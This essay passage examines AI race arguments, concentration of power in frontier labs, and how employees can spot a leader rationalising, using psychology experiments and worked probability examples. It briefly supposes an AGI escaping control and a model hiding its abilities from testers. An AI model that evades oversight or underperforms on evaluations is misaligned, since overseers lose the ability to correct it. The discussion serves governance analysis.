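One objection to the safeguards is that a leader powerful enough to make them necessary could also remove them. Davidson and colleagues reply that a government cannot change a supplier's terms of service alone, and that others who would lose influence could resist. They also think many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity came up, so even removable safeguards could prevent some attempts. And since nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power, even today's leaders have a reason to support protections against it.

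Davidson and colleagues want companies to tell more people what their AI can do, including many of their employees, legislators from every major party and independent auditors. They also want employees to keep their influence over AI development even after AI could replace them. These goals were still far from being met in September 2026. According to Chan and colleagues, reporting laws either did not adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or did not specify what companies had to measure.

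### The One Ring

Some people object to anyone having this much power, even someone who would use it kindly. They compare a single dominant AGI project to the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which can give its owner power over the rest of the world but corrupts people who try to use it for good.

A project that could take over the world would leave every other country, organisation and person at its mercy, even if it treated them very well. A slave with a kind master is still a slave, and the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are free only if nobody is able to dominate them. Persuading people to share your values, or getting rich by selling them something, does not wrong them in this way because they can refuse.

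The comparison also suggests how power corrupts. Most people behave well partly because they depend on others, who can criticise them or stop cooperating. Someone with overwhelming power no longer needs anyone's cooperation, so this pressure disappears. The same could happen to an organisation with that much power, which would also attract people who wanted the power for themselves.

So a winner's good intentions are not enough to support the race argument. Even if the lab or nation is right that it can be trusted, it takes something from everyone else by becoming able to dominate them.

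A supporter of racing can answer that if someone is going to have the Ring anyway, it should be someone kind. People who use the comparison accept that a single project might be unavoidable, or even the best choice available, but they would trust the decision more if the people making it had seriously looked for alternatives and admitted what was wrong with it. The answer also relies on the inevitability premise. In The Lord of the Rings, the heroes could destroy the Ring instead. For AI, the closest equivalent is a worldwide halt of the kind MIRI wants.

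### Why fewer holders might be safer

The case for keeping powerful AI in few hands starts with the concern that mass destruction could become cheap. As algorithms improve, training an AI of a given ability costs less, so a small group might eventually afford what only the richest companies can build today. If that AI could design a pandemic and there was no good defence, one malicious owner among thousands could cause a catastrophe.

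Defence may well be harder than attack. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make vaccines and give them out one by one. If attackers have the advantage, a central authority would need to control the most dangerous abilities before they spread, though it could still let everyone use AI for medicine and other safe purposes.

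More developers could also mean more chances of an accident. Suppose each project has an independent 5% chance of building an AGI that escapes control and does irreparable harm. The chance that at least one project causes such harm is 5% with one project, 14% with three and 26% with six. Unlike the unilateralist's curse, this increase in risk does not depend on anyone misjudging whether to act.

Several moderately secure labs could also be easier to steal from than one. Suppose, to use made-up figures, that spies have a 50% chance of stealing the AI from a single project. If they had to divide their efforts among three projects, their chance against each might fall to 33%, but their chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%.

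Wider access to powerful AI doesn't always protect people from a coup. *Mythos and AI enabled coups* predicted that rivals would soon match Anthropic's hacking model, and that a smaller group could then disrupt a country at a critical moment. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly caught up within about eight months, so the prediction about rivals was largely right.

Some supporters of central control think life under a few holders of power might be comfortable. If AI made goods and labour extremely cheap, a few of the people in charge could give everyone an excellent life at little cost to themselves. But everyone else would then depend on the goodwill of those few. Davidson and colleagues note that governments that live off natural resources instead of taxes often become less accountable to their citizens, and a government that lived off AI might become less accountable too.

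Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, takes the dangers of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously, but objects that a handful of private companies are using safety as grounds for deciding who may work at the frontier. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats neither concentration nor wide access as automatically safe, since much depends on whether people can challenge decisions. There are also many options between giving one holder control and giving everyone access. Davidson and colleagues, for example, would keep dangerous military abilities away from the public but have several government bodies oversee them. This would provide much of what the argument for few holders requires without relying on one person's good character.

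### One Western project or several?

Hadshar and Davidson ask in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024) whether Western countries should merge their AGI projects or shut down all but the leading one. They treat this mostly as a question about the United States.

A single project would end most of the racing between Western companies, though teams inside it might still compete. But regulation could also slow the companies down, and competition sometimes improves safety, for example when companies examine one another's systems. So the benefit of a single project depends on how badly the companies would behave without it.

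The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Combining all the Western computing power could lengthen the American lead and leave more time for a pause. But China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal the American project's work, or blockading Taiwan. The merged American project might also be slow and bureaucratic. And if Americans had created it to beat China, its leaders might find it politically harder to pause, even with a larger lead.

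A single project could also either improve or weaken security. It would have fewer systems to protect, and the government would probably help protect them, but such a valuable target would attract more serious attacks. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why the government couldn't secure several projects, though they say they are not security experts.

Hadshar and Davidson are most worried about concentrated power. If an AI project had no Western competitor, few outsiders would know enough to expose wrongdoing, and the project would have less reason to sell its best AI to anyone else. It would also work more closely with the government, leaving fewer independent centres of power. The law could require the project to let many companies sell its AI, but Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop it from ignoring such rules once it was powerful enough.

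Their best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good because of this concentration of power. They are very unsure, and list several ways they could be wrong, such as China being unable to speed up or regulation of several companies failing. They also put the chance of disaster from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who thought it much higher would have more reason to favour one slow, careful project.

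They don't think a single project is inevitable. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, a second company can enter, split the revenue and still cover its costs. Governments could also stop the leader from getting too far ahead, for example by requiring it to sell its rivals a model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one.

In the comments on the forum version of *Should there be just one western AGI project*, a reader argued that every extra project adds another chance of creating a catastrophic AI. Davidson replied that one good project could improve all the others by sharing a way to align AI, proving that ordinary training produces dangerous systems, or showing that a lab can be both safe and profitable. The reader estimated that these would have a 75%, 30% and 20% chance, respectively, of meaningfully reducing the risk if they happened,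 but doubted that companies would share valuable secrets.

Davidson thought that for the next few years, one good lab could help more than one bad lab could hurt, but that this could reverse once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world. A defender of having several projects later wrote that two would probably be better than either one or six. This is a sensible compromise if each project can check the other, but the two could also collude, or race as hard as six would.

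According to a footnote in the forum version, another reason for caution about having several labs is that fierce competition may make it easier for chief executives to justify skipping the checks that would reveal secret loyalties. Cotra also thinks that several equally strong companies could keep one another in check, but that a close race would leave them less time for safety.

The reader counted strict government control over who may train new models as centralisation, but Davidson did not, because no single project would own the technology. Davidson's distinction usefully separates the power to stop AI development from the power to build and use the most advanced AI. A regulator that could halt dangerous training at several labs might prevent some accidents without having a superintelligence of its own.

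Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) considers an alternative in which several countries build AGI together. That would give more countries a say, though people in other countries could still have good reason to object.

### When a lead need not mean unchecked power

A lab or nation can want a lead without wanting to escape control, if it accepts limits before it gets ahead. Chan and colleagues warn that legal and institutional safeguards can take years to set up, so if they are left until after the race is won, they may come too late.

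The lab or nation would have to say what its lead was for and what would end it. Outsiders can check a condition such as "until software companies have fixed the flaws that our model can find", but not "until the danger has passed". A fixed end date would let a rival simply wait. It would be better for any special powers to end each year unless a legislature renewed them, so that the leader had to make the case for keeping them. Musk's offer to dilute his control of OpenAI did not include this protection.

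Someone outside the project would also need to judge whether the threat was still real. Nobody independent of Groves was in a good position to say that the bomb project had lost its original purpose. For an AI project, legislators from different parties and independent experts could be given access to the evidence about the rival and the authority to order a halt.

The AI itself should not remove these checks. Cotra suggests requiring companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, and having an outside body verify that they do. She would also make companies sell any model they use internally, so that no company could keep the best AI to itself. Applied strictly, this second rule would have forced Anthropic either to sell Mythos before its safeguards were ready or to stop using it. For dangerous models, sharing access with auditors and several public bodies would be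 safer.

A power to slow AI development also needs limits. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed system could let a government slow every company except one it favoured. Published rules that applied equally to all companies, and a right to challenge decisions in court, would make this harder.

Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies includes limits on how they use AI at home, but it would restrict China's access to chips even before those limits are in place. Congress could link the two by making each renewal of the chip controls depend on progress toward passing the limits into law.

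## How employees could tell strategic reasoning from rationalisation

When a leader says the company must hurry to beat a rival, employees need to know whether that belief would change if the evidence did. They can't see why the leader holds it, and asking whether the leader is sincere does not help much, because people who are rationalising usually believe what they say.

### How people come to believe what suits them

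In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda distinguished the wish to be right from the wish to reach a particular conclusion. She argued that people with a favoured conclusion still try to be rational. They search their memories for facts and principles that support it, and accept it only if they can make a case that would persuade a neutral observer. They don't realise that they have searched only part of what they know, or that they might have justified the opposite conclusion if they had wanted to.

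People can't believe whatever they like. A chief executive would struggle to believe that a rival was about to overtake the company if the rival obviously had no chips. But the race argument leaves a lot of room for wishful thinking, because much of it concerns secret programmes, future technology and what other people would have done. People who are good at arguing can presumably justify more of what they want, and AI companies employ many such people.

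Kunda also reviewed experiments in which people who expected to justify their judgements to others relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. In some of these experiments, the expectation helped only if people had it before they saw the evidence. Time pressure made the same errors worse. A race adds time pressure, and secrecy leaves a leader with fewer people to answer to.

The psychologist Albert Bandura described a related process, moral disengagement, in which people keep their moral standards but stop applying them to something they are doing. They may tell themselves that the harm serves a worthy purpose, compare it with something worse that others do, or treat the responsibility as belonging to their superiors or to nobody in particular. The race argument makes all of these easy, because employees can see building a dangerous technology as a way to protect the world from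 a worse builder, and if someone will build it anyway, no individual engineer seems responsible. The argument can still be true, since the alternative is sometimes worse.

### The motorcycle experiments

Economists and psychologists have measured how taking a side changes people's judgement. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes an experiment that Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues published in 1995. Pairs of people read the same 27 pages about a motorcyclist who was suing a car driver for $100,000. Each person guessed how much a judge had awarded and earned a small bonus if the guess was close. The pair then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement, and their legal fees rose every five minutes. Some pairs learned who would play the motorcyclist and who would play the driver before they read the case, and others learned this only after guessing.

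Everyone had the same facts and the same reasons to settle, but the pairs who knew their roles from the start settled less often. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997), a review of this and similar studies, attributes the bias to people evaluating the information selectively. More information may not remove the bias, since *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) found that extra background information made people's judgements of fairness more self-serving.

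Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tested a remedy on 98 business students. About half the pairs had to list the weaknesses in their own case before they negotiated. Of these pairs, 4% failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. The average gap between the two sides' guesses was about $4,700, compared with $21,800. In earlier research, telling people about the bias had made no difference. They expected the other side to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

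The percentages come from small groups, with one failure among 23 pairs and nine among 26. In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the 1995 experiment and found a much smaller effect in the same direction. They considered the replication successful, although one of their statistical analyses favoured the view that there was no effect. The size of the bias is therefore uncertain, but listing weaknesses takes little enough effort to be worth trying.

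### When the conclusion is "we should have the power"

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008) concerns people who conclude that they should take power for the common good. Yudkowsky suggested that evolution shaped humans to sincerely believe they would rule better than the corrupt people in charge, and then to become corrupt once they ruled. He compared this to running on "corrupted hardware". If he was right, people would feel justified in taking power whether or not they were, so the feeling would be little evidence either way.

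His remedy was a rule against cheating to seize power for the good of the group, even when cheating really would benefit the group. He avoided saying "even when it seems to" because people would reply that in their case the benefit was real.

Yudkowsky offered no data for the evolutionary story, but the rule does not depend on it, because ambition and flattery could produce the same pattern. A more important limit is that the rule forbids cheating but not seeking power, so a company can attract more customers than its rivals without breaking it. The rule applies when someone uses the race to justify breaking a promise, hiding evidence or getting round a check.

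The rule is hard to reconcile with the pivotal acts Yudkowsky wrote about later. A lab leader who decided to destroy every rival's chips would be a human who had concluded that the common good required it. Yudkowsky thought a well-designed AI could lack the human tendency to be corrupted by power, but people would still choose when to use it and what to ask of it.

### What the staff have at stake

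Employees who judge a leader's argument have interests of their own. Many own company shares or options, which could lose value if the company slowed down. They also like their colleagues and want to think well of their own work.

Loyalty may bias judgement as much as money does. In an experiment reported in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010), people advised either the buyer or the seller of a company. They then gave the researchers a private estimate of its value, and earned a bonus if it was close to an expert panel's estimate, which was $14 million. Sellers' advisers put the value at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The advisers knew that their roles had affected their estimates, but greatly underestimated how much.

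Advisers paid a flat fee, who gained nothing from a higher or lower price, were also biased. Tying advisers' pay to the price made no clear difference to the bias. The experiment had only 56 advisers and a few dollars at stake, so it could easily have missed an effect of money, and an AI researcher's shares may be worth far more than a $3 bonus. But the result suggests that an employee who gave up all equity could still be biased by working for one side.

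Selection also makes a company's staff look more united than people outside it. Suppose half of all qualified researchers find the race argument convincing, and these researchers are nine times as likely as the others to join a frontier lab. Then 90% of the lab's researchers will find it convincing, so agreement among colleagues is weak evidence that the argument is right. Selection can affect groups of critics in the same way.

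Most employees see only part of the evidence. Someone who trains models may know how long a safety test takes but not whether a rival is really three months behind.

### An employee who explained himself in public

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained why he was taking a job helping to design Claude's character. He thought the technology that Anthropic and similar companies were building had at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future. He wrote that no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that no one had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. In his view, the only viable justifications for trying to build it relied on the possibility that someone else would. He added that some versions of this justification were bad, such as "I want to be part of the action".

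He joined because he thought working at Anthropic might be the best way for him to help the transition to advanced AI go well. He also thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, because a frontier company can set good standards for the industry, study dangerous behaviour in its models and share the evidence. He felt worse about the AI industry when he imagined it without Anthropic, though he noted that one should also imagine what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. His decision did not depend on the company's overall effect, because he thought his own work could be worthwhile even if that effect was harmful.

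Carlsmith also took precautions. He had published many of his views on AI before he had a job to protect, so other people can check whether those views change. He agreed with Anthropic that he needed its approval only for writing about his work there, and said he would treat losing the time or freedom to write publicly as a strong reason to leave. He planned to arrange his finances so that he would be comfortable quitting or seeing his shares lose value.

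On the LessWrong version of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a reader asked why someone who might have to judge a model unsafe should own Anthropic shares that would fall in value if he did. Carlsmith replied that the conflict was real, but he would accept the equity for now and keep thinking about it. He wanted to give some of the money away, and he also cared about security, freedom and helping his family.

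Another Anthropic employee wrote that equity hardly affected their decisions, and that they might never have thought about it when arguing for something commercially costly. A reader replied that people don't notice everything that influences them, which fits what Moore and colleagues found. The employee had pledged half of their equity to charity, and said that Anthropic would match such gifts from relatively early staff three to one. But even people who plan to give away all their shares have a reason to want the price to stay high, especially if they think the charities do a lot of good.

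One critic accused Carlsmith of "tying himself in knots to justify taking the job". Someone else replied that he had just weighed the arguments differently. Nobody can settle this from the essay, because a careful thinker and a skilled rationaliser might both have written it. The essay is still useful because readers can compare his later actions with it. He thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and the essay would be more useful if he had said what would show that it had come.

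### Why no single answer is proof

Researchers find it hard to separate wishes from beliefs even in experiments. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) explain in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* that people may readily accept welcome evidence because they want it to be true or because it fits what they already believed. These explanations could both apply to someone who started a lab out of fear of a rival, since that person believes in the race and wants to run the lab. It can even be reasonable to look harder for flaws in evidence against a belief if the belief was already well founded.

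Employees can do better by looking at how a leader behaves over time. Seven questions help with this, though each can mislead.

### Would the leader accept the argument from a rival?

"We can be trusted with this" sounds less convincing from a competitor, so an employee can test the reasoning by swapping the names and asking whether the leader would still accept it. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal, for example, would have China rely on a victorious America's promise not to interfere in its affairs. Few Americans would rely on the same promise from a China that was about to win. His plan might still be the best one available, but an employee who has tried the swap will be less surprised if China refuses.

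Swapping the two sides in the argument misleads when they are different. An American physicist in 1942 could reject a German physicist's case for building the bomb without being a hypocrite. A leader who claims such a difference should be able to name it and point to evidence that someone on neither side could check.

### What finding would end the race, and did anyone write it down first?

People can easily find reasons to carry on if they wait until they see the evidence to decide what would be bad enough to make them stop. Writing the condition down in advance makes this harder. Anthropic published such a condition in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, with a promise to pause if it was met. When the company replaced that promise in February 2026, outsiders could compare the old and new wording and argue about its reasons.

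A company that drops a condition may still be acting in good faith, because the condition may have been a poor one. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, told an interviewer that he could not name a level of capability at which a company should stop. Speaking only for himself, he said he would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, he would ask whether stopping would persuade governments and other companies to act, or only make them laugh.

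This is sensible, but a leader who makes that judgement under pressure can always decide that stopping would achieve nothing. The company could at least write down in advance whom it would consult and what response would be enough.

### Has the conclusion outlived its original reason?

If people keep a conclusion after their stated reason for it has disappeared, they may have held it for some other reason. Most scientists at Los Alamos kept working on the bomb after the danger from Germany had passed, although Rotblat left.

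But people often have several reasons from the beginning, and events can supply a good new one, as the war with Japan did. Employees can learn more by asking whether anyone reopened the decision. They can ask when the leaders learned that the old reason no longer applied, and whether those leaders would have started the project for the new reason alone.

### Does the argument ever cost the speaker anything?

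Someone who truly fears losing to China should sometimes support policies that are bad for their own company, such as expensive security rules or sharing research with an American competitor. OpenAI's suggestions for Trump's AI Action Plan cited China in support of every proposal. When people use an argument only to support what they already wanted, it is probably not the reason for their recommendations.

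A policy that suits the speaker can still be right, and a company can make a small sacrifice to win trust before asking for something much bigger. Anthropic's six-week training delay is some, but not strong, evidence that it would accept a longer one. Even Carlsmith, who expects Anthropic to do a lot of good, is wary of counting on good actions that would cripple its business. Employees can look for past sacrifices about as large as the one the leader is now promising.

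### Was there a less concentrated way to do it?

Even if the danger is real and time is short, a leader may ask for more control than the plan's stated purpose requires, and that purpose cannot explain the extra control. General Groves, for example, ran the American atomic bomb project and also controlled the intelligence about the German one. Someone else could have judged that intelligence, probably without delaying the bomb.

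Sharing power has risks too. The British scientists who joined the Manhattan Project included the spy Klaus Fuchs. A leader may therefore have had a good reason to reject a more open plan. Employees can ask which alternatives the leader considered and what was wrong with each.

### Who outside can check the facts?

American intelligence officials could investigate Altman's 2017 claim about a secret Chinese AGI project, but OpenAI's staff had no way to.

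Outsiders may lean towards whoever hires them. Moore and colleagues gave about 130 professional auditors five accounting cases that the rules did not clearly settle. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an investor. So embedded evaluators will be more trustworthy if someone other than the AI company chooses and pays them. They also need the right facts. An evaluator who sees everything inside one company may still not know how far behind its rival is.

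### When will the leader give the power back?

Emergency powers should end with the emergency. A leader who can't describe how they would end is in effect asking for a permanent change. Musk's 2017 offer to dilute his control of OpenAI shows how temporary control could become permanent, because his own appointees could have blocked the dilution.

Who decides when the power ends matters more than whether the leader gives an end date. A leader may honestly give no date, since nobody knows how long a danger will last, and may later extend any date they do give. If outsiders must regularly renew the power, employees don't have to rely on the leader's forecast or promise.

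### A rival three months behind

Suppose a leader tells the staff that a rival is three months behind, so the company must skip outside testing of its new model. One employee can't tell whether the leader is reasoning strategically or rationalising, and starts at even odds. The employee then learns three things, and estimates how likely each would be in either case:

- **The leader drops a stop condition.** Last year the company agreed to stop training if a model hid its abilities from testers. A model has now done this, and the leader abandons the agreement. The employee thinks there is an 80% chance that a rationalising leader would do so, and a 30% chance that a strategic one would, perhaps because the condition was badly written.
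- **The leader accepts a costly outside check.** An independent panel will examine the evidence about the rival, and the leader promises to follow its finding even if this costs the company a month. The chances are 20% for a rationalising leader and 60% for a strategic one.
- **The leader writes a fluent memo.** The chance is 90% either way.

For each event, the employee divides its chance if the leader is rationalising by its chance if the leader is not, then multiplies the odds of rationalisation by the result. After the leader drops the condition, the odds are 0.8 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.67 to 1, a probability of 73%. Accepting the check multiplies the odds by 0.2 ÷ 0.6, or one third, lowering them to about 0.89 to 1.

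| What the employee has learned so far | Odds multiplied by | Chance that the leader is rationalising |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 50% |
| The leader drops the stop condition | 2.67 | 73% |
| The leader accepts the outside check | 0.33 | 47% |
| The leader writes the memo | 1 | 47% |

The memo doesn't help employees tell strategic reasoning from rationalisation, because a leader doing either would write one. As Kunda explained, people who are rationalising also try to make a case that would convince a neutral reader. The memo may contain facts worth checking, but its fluency is no evidence of how the leader reached the conclusion.

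These figures are invented, and others would give different results. If 60% of strategic leaders would have dropped the condition, dropping it would raise the probability of rationalisation only to 57%. An employee who trusted the leader more, and started at 20%, would move up to 40% after the dropped condition and down to 18% after the leader accepted the panel. The calculation also assumes that the two clues are independent. If the leader accepted the panel mainly to calm people who were angry about the dropped condition, that acceptance should count for less.

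An employee who wants to stay at the company may choose reassuring estimates without noticing. It helps to write the estimates down before the leader acts and to compare them with those of a colleague who would rather leave.

### Sincere people can be wrong

Even if the employee were certain that the leader was reasoning strategically, the plan to skip testing could be a mistake. The scientists who feared a German bomb in 1942 had reasonable grounds, but they were wrong about what Germany was doing. A rationalising leader can also be right, since a convenient conclusion is sometimes true.

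Checking the plan is often quicker than judging the motives behind it. If the outside tests take six weeks, a company with a three-month lead will still be about six weeks ahead when they finish. The company's own figures then don't justify skipping the tests, whatever its motives.

The leader might reply that the estimate of three months is uncertain and the rival could be closer. Suppose the tests have a 4% chance of catching a flaw that would otherwise cause a catastrophe, and waiting for them has a 10% chance of letting the rival get ahead, which would raise the chance of a catastrophe by 20 percentage points. Skipping the tests adds 4 points of risk, while waiting adds 10% × 20, or 2 points, so the company should wait. But if the rival had a 30% chance of getting ahead, waiting would add 6 points and skipping the tests would be safer.

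The employee's most useful question is therefore whether the rival's chance is closer to 10% or 30%. The leader's motives matter if the leader is the only source for that estimate. They also matter because a leader who is rationalising will probably find a reason to skip the next test too.

### What staff can ask for when they cannot tell

Employees who can't work out a leader's motives can ask for safeguards that they would want either way:

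- **A written case against the plan.** The leaders list its main weaknesses before they decide, as the students did in the motorcycle experiment. Someone who disagrees with the plan should add to the list, because leaders may choose weaknesses that are easy to answer.
- **A second reader for the secret evidence.** If most staff can't see the evidence about a rival, someone who does not report to the leader should see it and tell them whether it supports the claim.
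- **A smaller step.** The company could run a shorter test or release the model to a few partners first. Employees should push hardest for this when the full plan would be difficult to reverse.
- **A review date and a stop condition.** The board and the outside evaluators should each have a copy, so that the leader cannot quietly change them.
- **A safe way to object.** Staff need written permission to take safety concerns to the board, the evaluators or a regulator without losing their jobs or shares.

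They could also ask the company to give people who judge safety cash instead of equity. Their total pay would have to stay comparable because, as Carlsmith points out, some good researchers might otherwise choose to work on making models more capable. Even then, the experiments by Moore and colleagues suggest that paying in cash would not remove bias from loyalty.

A leader may have good reasons to refuse some of these requests. For example, showing people the evidence about a rival could expose a source. But secrecy is no reason to refuse to set a review date, and urgency is a poor reason to refuse to write a list of weaknesses, which takes an afternoon. Refusing even the easy requests is some evidence that the leader is rationalising.

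These requests are easier to make before a crisis and harder to ignore when many employees make them together. Individual employees can also write down what would make them quit and save enough money to be able to do so. A friend outside the company could keep a copy of what they wrote and ask about it if any of those things happens.
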